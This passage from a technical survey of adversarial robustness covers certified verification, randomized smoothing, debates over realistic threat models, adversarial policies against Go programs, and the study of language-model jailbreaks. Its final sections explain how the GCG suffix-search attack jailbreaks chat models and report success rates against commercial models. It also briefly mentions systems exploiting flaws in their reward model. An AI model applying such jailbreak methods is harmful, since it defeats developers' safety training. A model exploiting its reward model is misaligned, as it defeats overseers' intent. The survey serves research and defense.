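and the correct label leads its only rival by h₁ − h₂ − 0.5. On the original image the lead is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3. The label is safe if the lead stays positive for every permitted pair of pixels.

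The sum x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so its ReLU never changes it. If x₁ is at least x₂, the lead simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ is smaller, h₂ is zero and the lead is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is above 0.3. The smallest possible lead is therefore 0.1, so no attack can succeed.

Each additional ReLU that could be either active or inactive may double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), also from Stanford, avoids checking most of these cases. It lets a ReLU's output be wrong for its input at first and corrects such errors as it searches. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

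The Reluplex paper tested its method on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks took up less than 3 megabytes and replaced a 2-gigabyte table of advice. Earlier certification methods had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a bad answer in an encounter that was not simulated. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. It also found an input for which one network's advice did not match the table.

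Katz and colleagues also checked adversarial robustness around five input points. For one of them, proving that no ℓ∞ change of up to 0.01 altered the advice took 6 seconds, while proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. These networks have only five input values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

### Bounds that training can tighten

A faster method computes a lower bound on the lead instead of its exact minimum. The simplest version passes intervals through the network. In the example, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, so h₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.3. The lead is then at least 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1. This bound is negative, so it doesn't prove that the label is safe, even though it is. The bound is too low because the method treats h₁ and h₂ separately and combines h₁ = 0.7, which requires x₁ to be at its lowest, with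 h₂ = 0.3, which requires x₁ to be at its highest.

A convex relaxation keeps track of how the values depend on the pixels. Let z be the input to a ReLU and h its output. If z can range from a negative number ℓ to a positive number u, the relaxation allows any h that satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

These three lines form a triangle around the bent graph of the ReLU. For h₂, ℓ is −0.1 and u is 0.3, so h₂ is at most 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075. Substituting this bound shows that the lead is at least 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.575, which has a minimum of 0.05 when both pixels are at their lowest. This is below the lead's true minimum of 0.1, but it is positive, so it proves the label safe.

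Wong and Kolter (2017), at Carnegie Mellon, applied this relaxation to networks with several layers in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Finding the best bound requires solving a large linear program for each image and each wrong label. They used the program's dual instead, a companion problem in which any valid solution gives a valid bound, though not necessarily the best one. Once the range of every ReLU's input is known, a single backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution.

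This made the bound fast enough to compute during training, where it replaced the loss that PGD finds. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, they proved that no attack could push the error rate above 5.82%, and PGD pushed it to 4.11%. The method raised the error rate on unaltered images from 1.07% to 1.80%.

Raghunathan and colleagues developed their bound at about the same time. Their method calculates a limit on how steeply the lead can change anywhere within the budget. Flattening the gradient only at the original image can defeat FGSM, but it doesn't improve this limit. The method uses semidefinite programming, another kind of convex optimization, and worked only for networks with one hidden layer.

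Wong and Kolter supplied a network of the same design for comparison:

| Bound used in training | Errors under PGD | Semidefinite bound on errors | Linear bound on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound is nearly useless on the network trained with the other, even though PGD doesn't fool either network very often. A missing certificate is therefore poor evidence that a model is vulnerable. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang later found a tighter relaxation that gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it (*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, 2018).

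Training can make even interval bounds useful. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks to have tight intervals by choosing the loss carefully and adjusting the training settings over time. The method was fast and beat more sophisticated ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

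Wong and Kolter's method was still hard to scale. Their small MNIST network took five hours to train and needed between 100 and 1,000 times the usual computation. The method also had to run the equivalent of one extra example through the network for every input value, which Wong and Kolter called completely infeasible for ImageNet.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, got around the size problem by proving something about a classifier's answers under random noise, without analyzing its internals. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used the idea to certify an ImageNet classifier, but with a looser guarantee. The procedure works as follows:

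1. Train a classifier on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value.
2. Run it on 100 noisy copies of the image to be classified, and note the most common label.
3. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
4. From the count, calculate a lower limit p on the label's true probability, with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above one half, return the label and a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

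The certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed value falls below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and no change with an ℓ2 size below 0.64 can alter the smoothed classifier's label.

The proof works because changing the image by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how quickly the label can lose its majority. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. For that classifier, the label's probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, a change of size 0.3 lowers it to 75%, and one of size 0.64 lowers it to 50%. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

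"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" reported 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet against changes within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. Adding more noise to the images allows a larger radius but makes them harder to recognize. At a radius of 3.0, certified accuracy was 12% and clean accuracy was 44%.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. With only 100 noisy copies, the smoothed classifier could give a label without a certificate in 0.15 seconds, but it abstained on 12% of images. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p is only about 0.99993, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ. The certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling.

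The guarantee is also much weaker in ℓ∞ terms. An ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 change of 0.64 spread evenly across them changes each by less than half a brightness level. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows ℓ2 changes of up to 6.1. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that researchers have tried other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, and mentions negative results for smoothing.

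### Certified accuracy in 2026

Much recent work builds the guarantee into the network. A network has a Lipschitz constant of K if changing its input by some ℓ2 distance never changes its output by more than K times that distance. If the correct label's score is 0.6 above the next highest, and this lead has a Lipschitz constant of 2, no change to the input smaller than 0.3 can overturn it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that certifying a prediction this way takes only one run of the network.

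It is hard to keep K small without severely limiting what the network can learn. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid K, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) of Carnegie Mellon used layers with a constant of 1, built largely from operations that preserve distances exactly. This let them scale up to two billion parameters.

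Other researchers still train ordinary ReLU networks and certify them afterward. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for several. The table compares some of these certified models with the leading RobustBench model:

| Data and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
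| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | RobustBench record | 93.68% | 73.71% (tested) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ReLU network in VNN-COMP | 57.19% | 35.49% (proved) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | ReLU network in VNN-COMP | 83.54% | 66.04% (proved) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% (proved) |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% (proved) |

At 8/255, the certified network classifies fewer images correctly without an attack than the RobustBench model does under attack. It may not be the best certified model at this budget, since *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) says that Lipschitz methods lead there. LipNeXt's 81.7% is much higher, but it is for an ℓ2 change of 36/255, which is less than one brightness level per value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image.

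Smoothing still gives higher certified accuracy on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% at a radius of 1.0 in 2019, compared with LipNeXt's 22.4%, although LipNeXt's certificates hold with certainty and take far less computation. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at a radius of 1.5, using smoothing noise. Some of the strongest smoothing methods use diffusion models, a type of image generator, and are slow. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes an alternative that runs 9 to 12 times faster but certifies fewer ImageNet images.

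Exact checking has improved a lot since Reluplex. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each of the aircraft properties, some of which originally took days. Vibecheck, a tool that two people at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second of thirteen. But the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on 14.33% of images for one CIFAR-10 network.

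The software that produces proofs can have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the competition's fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Many proofs also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round it, which adds some doubt. The competition's organizers hope eventually to require proofs of robustness that others can check.

### Certificates for language models

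The certificates available for language models are much narrower. Text has no obvious equivalent of a perturbation budget, because a small change to a sentence can reverse its meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

One set of problems in the verification competition concerns text, including questions about whether a chatbot is human. For each sentence, the designers generated variations, used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The tools try to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. Such a proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

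Other work applies smoothing to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and goes by the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal guarantee. If each altered copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the chance that at least half of N copies fail is

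Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With ten copies and α = 0.8, this is 99.4%. The calculation is sound, but α comes from an assumption that the attack stops working once k or more characters of its added text change. Cohen and colleagues didn't need such an assumption, because they measured p on the specific image and proved what it implied for every small change to that image.

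*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the assumption rarely holds. As more characters changed, the success of two known attacks declined gradually and did not drop to zero. The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack fails with at least a certain probability, and estimates that probability from data. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but it may not hold for a new attack that behaves differently from those in the data.

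Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, come closer to the image certificates. They randomly remove parts of the prompt to make many copies and combine the results, which gives an ℓ0 guarantee against a limited number of changes. If a method of this kind keeps 10 random words out of 50 in each copy, and an attacker has changed 3, about 50.4% of the copies contain none of the changed words and are the same as if there had been no attack. With 4 changed words, the figure falls to 39.7%.

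A guarantee like this can cover a few altered words, but not a rewrite of the whole request. It also shows only that the combined result stays the same, so it doesn't help if the model already complies with the original request. Cheng and colleagues report that their defense cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on the language model Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. The 1.2% figure comes from testing, so a stronger attack could still raise it.

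## Were small pixel changes a realistic safety threat?

Most research on attacking and defending image classifiers follows the same rules. The attacker gets an image drawn at random from the test set, may change it by at most ε under an ℓp norm, and wins if the classifier then mislabels it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton found these rules in well over fifty papers on defenses, many of which called small changes a security danger. The researchers looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, but couldn't find one.

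### Five kinds of attacker

They sorted attackers by what they may submit to the system:

| What the attacker may submit | Who picks the starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A version that nobody can tell from the original | Chance | None found |
| Any version that keeps the content | Chance | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Anything that seems genuine to a person | The attacker | A command to a voice assistant, hidden in an advertisement |
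| Anything that carries a particular message or function | The attacker | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | The attacker | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that compares the stream with the original broadcast. The fight must stay watchable, but viewers want the stream to get through, so they will put up with cropping, wide borders or a camera pointed at a television, all of which pirates already use. ℓp norms are a poor measure of such changes, since shifting a picture by a single pixel is a large change under any of these norms, although a person would hardly notice it.

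Attacks on voice assistants come closer to fitting the standard rules. An attacker might hide an order to unlock a door in a voicemail message or a television advertisement. Carlini and others had shown that devices obey some noises that people can't understand, and that an attacker can make a speech recognizer mishear a recording by altering it so slightly that it remains 99% similar to the original. But disguising the order helps only if someone is in the room to get suspicious and the device doesn't confirm the order aloud. Even then, the attacker can compose a harmless-sounding recording from scratch instead of altering one they didn't choose.

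Gilmer and colleagues were equally unconvinced by other examples in the literature. A driver who alters a license plate so that a traffic camera misreads it may only trigger a human review, and a spray that overexposes the photograph would work better. If a cash machine misreads an altered check, a bank teller who looks at the image will reverse the payment.

An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the classifier makes a mistake. Adversarial training makes this easier. The MIT group's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 12.7% of unaltered test images, so an attacker needs about 8 tries on average, compared with about 21 for the ordinary network.

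Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with the others here and argued in a separate passage that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. Designers should therefore estimate how often attackers will be present. For the MIT network, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on ordinary images and raises it by 42.3 points on attacked ones. If a share p of all inputs comes from attackers, the training raises overall accuracy when 42.3p is greater than 7.9(1 − p), or when p is above about 16%.

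Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MIT group's MNIST network, then the best defense known under the standard rules, and required only that people could still read the digit. Changing background pixels, at least a few pixels away from the pen strokes, reduced accuracy to zero. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, took a median of six tries to fool the network and required no knowledge of it. Neither attack contradicts the MIT group's claim, which covered only ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, but they suggest that the defense would do little to stop someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter.

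### What attackers do in practice

Four years later, researchers from universities and industry checked whether criminals use the methods in the academic papers. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

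They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, so experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the attackers had used techniques known for decades.

Many real systems also give an attacker little information. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The outer layers stop attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of test queries, and few events ever reach the layer where most of the deep learning happens. The system's response isn't instantaneous and draws on several layers at once, so a spammer can't easily tell why a message failed.

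Skill can replace computation too. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure what an attack costs, including labor. They found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Three of these papers gave a cost in dollars, and none counted labor.

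This is good evidence about common crime but weaker evidence about rare or skilled attackers, whose successes may never reach a public database. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote of their title's claim, "We cannot prove it (yet)." The claim has held up so far in at least one field, network intrusion detection, where *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their finding that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients.

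Attackers may search for adversarial examples without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could make random changes to a file and keep whichever works best. Graham-Cumming's 2004 spam experiment used feedback in much the same way.

### Why study an unrealistic attacker?

In their 2019 advice on evaluating defenses, Carlini and colleagues, who again included Goodfellow, conceded that the ℓp threat model is "highly limited" and doesn't match real threats well. They defended it by arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. The pirate who is free to crop the video is also free to alter its pixels slightly, and can evade any detector that fails against slight alterations.

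This reasoning works when a realistic attacker can find and make the small changes. It works less well for malware, because a malware writer edits a program and may not be able to set the detector's input features one by one. A spammer facing Facebook's layers can't easily find the right changes.

Even where the argument holds, it shows only that robustness to small changes is necessary, not that progress on it brings progress on anything else. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended ℓp changes as a toy problem in 2014 and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. But the best solutions were networks trained directly on the toy problem, and their robustness did not seem to carry over.

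Carlini and colleagues also argue that attacks are relevant to accidents, because an attacker's search can expose rare faults that random testing would miss. Gilmer's earlier work with other colleagues supports this. On an artificial dataset, an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose error rate was below one in a hundred million.

The argument is stronger when the attack fails. If a determined attacker can't make a system misbehave within certain limits, the system is unlikely to misbehave by chance within them. If the attack succeeds, the failure may still almost never occur by accident, because random noise does much less harm than adversarial changes. The share of FGSM images that fool a self-driving car's camera system is therefore a poor guide to how often the car will misread a sign in the rain.

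### Glasses, road signs and a turtle

Several groups showed that adversarial examples can work outside a computer. Early critics could reasonably doubt this, because a camera captures an object from changing angles and in changing light. Sharif and colleagues made eyeglass frames that let the wearer impersonate someone else to a face recognition system. Evtimov and colleagues altered stop signs so that a classifier misclassified them. Athalye and colleagues optimized the surface pattern of a toy turtle over many simulated views and 3D-printed it, and a classifier classified the turtle as a rifle from most angles.

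These experiments answered the doubt about feasibility, but most of them did not follow the standard rules. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the altered stop signs were "far from subtle." Someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works on every model. Since wind sometimes knocks signs down, a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even if nobody attacks it. Carlini and colleagues add that few people would gain financially from making such cars crash.

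A similar objection applies to the glasses. An impostor who has to get past a guard would prefer a good prosthetic mask that fools both the guard and the camera, and if there is no guard, the impostor has no reason to use a subtle disguise.

Slight rotations and shifts of an image are a more ordinary danger. Logan Engstrom and colleagues at MIT found that they are often enough to make a classifier fail, and that trying them at random was already an effective way to find errors. A camera may produce such changes without an attacker. Most of them lie far outside the usual ℓp budgets, so a defense can meet its stated claim and still offer no protection against them.

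### Features that people cannot see

A separate reason for studying small changes has nothing to do with attackers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the changes reveal what classifiers have learned. The group, at MIT, defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

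E [ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst permitted change δ:

E [ min y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust, like the many weak features in the problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Take a training image, say of a dog, and change it slightly until the classifier labels it a cat.
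3. Relabel the image "cat," although people still see a dog.
4. Do the same to the whole training set, and train a new classifier on nothing else.
5. Test the new classifier on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They chose the new labels either at random or by a fixed rule, such as turning every dog into a cat.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
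|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the more striking result. A classifier that learned from what people see in those images would call dogs cats and get almost every test image wrong. The new classifier reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so the tiny changes toward "cat" must have contained information that also helps to recognize real cats.

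In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not just on the training method.

Their account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models, since different networks trained on similar data will pick up similar non-robust features. They trained five types of network on the altered images. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

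The journal Distill invited other researchers to respond and published the exchange as *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both at OpenAI, were skeptical at first, but each reproduced the relabeling experiment. Goh found that some visible features had leaked into the version with random labels and accounted for a little of the accuracy there, but he found no sign of leakage under the fixed rule. Eric Wallace, at the Allen Institute for AI, showed that a network can also learn from other kinds of wrongly labeled images, such as those another model misclassified.

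In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that contain no useful features by searching for changes that fool one network while ten others, trained the same way, still give the right answer. On CIFAR-10, these changes fooled their target network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the relabeling experiment, a classifier trained on these examples got 2.5% of the ordinary test images right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD examples.

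Nakkiran also described a task with no non-robust features. The classifier must tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a large network trained until it had memorized the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel.

The MIT researchers accepted these results. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they explained that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing bugs from a model won't get rid of the problem. The experiments support this more limited claim well.

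Researchers still disagree about why small pixel changes fool neural networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. If 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5. In small artificial networks, increasing this overlap generally made the network less robust, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training, using an indirect measure of overlap.

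*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines this with the MIT account. It argues that adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store and therefore less overlap. On artificial data where the non-robust features were known in advance, the network dropped exactly those features.

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made a broader criticism in the Distill discussion. They saw non-robust features as one case of a familiar problem, in which models rely on superficial patterns that stop working when conditions change. A network can, for example, classify half of ImageNet correctly from fine detail alone, in images that look plain gray to people. Training against small pixel changes made networks less sensitive to such detail but more sensitive to coarser changes. In one test, it lowered accuracy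 on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. A car maker would probably consider this a bad trade, because cars encounter fog more often than they encounter attackers with access to the model's gradients.

### Go programs that lose to bad players

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether adversarial attacks work against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. If vulnerability to such attacks came only from weak models or from an artificial rule about pixels, a system with superhuman skill at an adversarial game should be safe from them. The researchers worked at MIT, Berkeley, McGill and FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit.

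The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network for its evaluation of any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. Training rewarded it for beating KataGo, not for playing well in general.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that prevented such passes and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo apparently did not detect the danger in time.

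| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the ring attack |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 positions | 95.7% |
| 10 million positions | 72% |

The first two results are for the version with the added rule. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Yet amateurs can beat the attackers, which play poorly but each exploit one specific weakness. The ring attack also worked on other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out by themselves.

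KataGo's developer added positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The developer then trained on examples of that attack, but another version of it won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The lower win rates suggest that the training helped. However, it did not teach KataGo to handle rings in general, although people find these positions easy.

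The Go results support both sides of the dispute about pixels. They confirm the warning that high average performance can hide severe failures, which is the main reason for studying worst cases. But the researchers found these failures by letting the attacker make any legal move, as Gilmer and colleagues had recommended, and a perturbation budget would not have helped.

### How the topic came to count as AI safety

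Much of the early university work had ordinary scientific funding. Ilyas and colleagues, for example, acknowledge six grants from the US National Science Foundation and support from Microsoft, Intel, a joint MIT-IBM laboratory, and the chip maker Analog Devices. They present adversarial robustness as a question about machine learning. People who worried about the long-term risks of AI did not at first treat the subject as central.

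*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, did not list adversarial examples among its five problems, but it mentioned them when discussing systems that learn to exploit flaws in their own reward. If a neural network scores a system's behavior and the system learns to maximize that score, it may find behavior that the network wrongly rates as excellent. The system then acts as the attacker, so there is reason to want robust networks even when no person intends an attack and the changes aren't small.

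The subject had become more prominent by 2021, when *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks, Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, made robustness one of four main research areas, alongside monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems in which people use machine learning. Schulman and Steinhardt had also helped write the 2016 agenda. The new agenda encouraged researchers to go beyond imperceptible changes and study attacks that people can notice and attacks that the defender has not foreseen.

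In the same year Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of work on risks from advanced AI, made grants for robustness research at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Tübingen. Recipients included Wagner, Mądry and Hein, who had already worked on adversarial examples for years, so the grants brought existing university groups into AI safety more than they created new ones.

Hendrycks was a safety researcher who considered robustness essential but the standard image problem marginal. Two years before the 2021 agenda, he and Gilmer had urged researchers to stop concentrating on small gradient-based changes, which they thought had little to do with security or real-world reliability, and to use harder and more varied tests instead. Jailbreaks of language models soon became a more realistic case, because a user can type anything and has no need to hide it.

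## How jailbreaks came to be studied as adversarial examples

The first people to jailbreak chatbots were mostly users, who got around refusals by, for example, inventing an innocent reason for a request. Their successes were anecdotal and hard to study scientifically. In 2023, researchers who had spent years attacking image classifiers began to treat jailbreaks as adversarial examples, so that a program could search for them.

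### From pixels to words

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1%, but can only change a token by replacing it with a different one, which may change the meaning completely. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it gives only a rough guess at the effect of replacing a token.

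Jailbreaks also don't need the perturbation budget, which limited changes to an image so that its correct label stayed the same. A developer who wants a chatbot to refuse to explain how to build a bomb wants it to refuse however the user words the request, so the attack doesn't have to stay close to any original input. Disguise may matter more in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads for someone else.

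It is also harder to tell whether a jailbreak has succeeded, because someone has to judge whether the response is harmful, whereas a label is either right or wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that non-experts have trouble telling whether instructions for a bomb would work.

The table also uses comparisons from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025).

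| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixel values, which can change slightly | Tokens, which an attacker can only replace, add or remove |
| Limit on the attacker | Usually a budget under an ℓp norm | Usually none except the length of the input |
| Success | A wrong label | A harmful response, according to a person or another model |
| Typical attacker | Often hypothetical | A user, or someone who plants text for the model to read |
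| Access in most tests | Full | Often only through a company's service |
| Strongest attacks | Gradient search | Often prompts written by people |
| Aim of adversarial training | Keep the output the same near each input | Rule out certain outputs for every input |

One of the five warning signs, an attack that fails even with no limit on the size of the change, is less useful for language models. Attacks on these models usually have no such limit, and Schwinn and colleagues note that they still often fail without considerable human effort.

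### Weak attacks on text, strong attacks on images

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested whether existing automated attacks could make chatbots use toxic language. They chose this goal because a program can check for it by searching for a particular offensive word. The attacker controlled only the user's message, not the markers that a chat program adds around it.

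When allowed to choose 30 tokens, the better of two attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model without safety training, but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, an open chat model trained to avoid harmful output. The low rate on Vicuna meant that either the model was robust or the attacks were too weak.

To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers ran the attacks on problems they knew had a solution, a check that Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed for attacks in general. They tried up to a million token sequences by brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely token. They then tested whether each attack could make GPT-2 produce the same token. One attack solved 11% of these problems and the other 3%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved only 31% and 10%. Their failure against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence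 that Vicuna was robust.

Some language models accept images as well as text, and an attacker can change an image's pixels gradually. Carlini and colleagues ran PGD on the images given to four such models and made them produce toxic text every time, in at most 500 steps. Safety training had evidently not removed the behavior. The researchers conjectured that a better method of searching through text would work on text-only models too.

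### Automated suffix search

The conjecture proved right within about a month. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described an attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The group included Carlini, Nasr and Carnegie Mellon's Kolter, who had worked on certified defenses.

GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and searches for a suffix, a string of tokens to add after it, that makes the model likely to begin its response by agreeing. A model that has begun to comply usually continues. GCG uses the gradient to find promising token replacements, tries a random selection of them, and keeps the best. Using the summed loss over many requests and several models produces a suffix that works more widely.

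For Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, the researchers built one suffix using 25 harmful requests. It worked on 84% of 100 new requests, compared with 35% for the best earlier method. Suffixes built for a single request worked only 56% of the time. The single-request searches could in principle have found a suffix as good as the shared one, so they probably missed suffixes that would have worked.

The researchers also built suffixes on open models and tried them on commercial ones, using 388 requests. The table gives the attack success rates:

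| Model | Request alone | Best short suffix | At least one of several suffixes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

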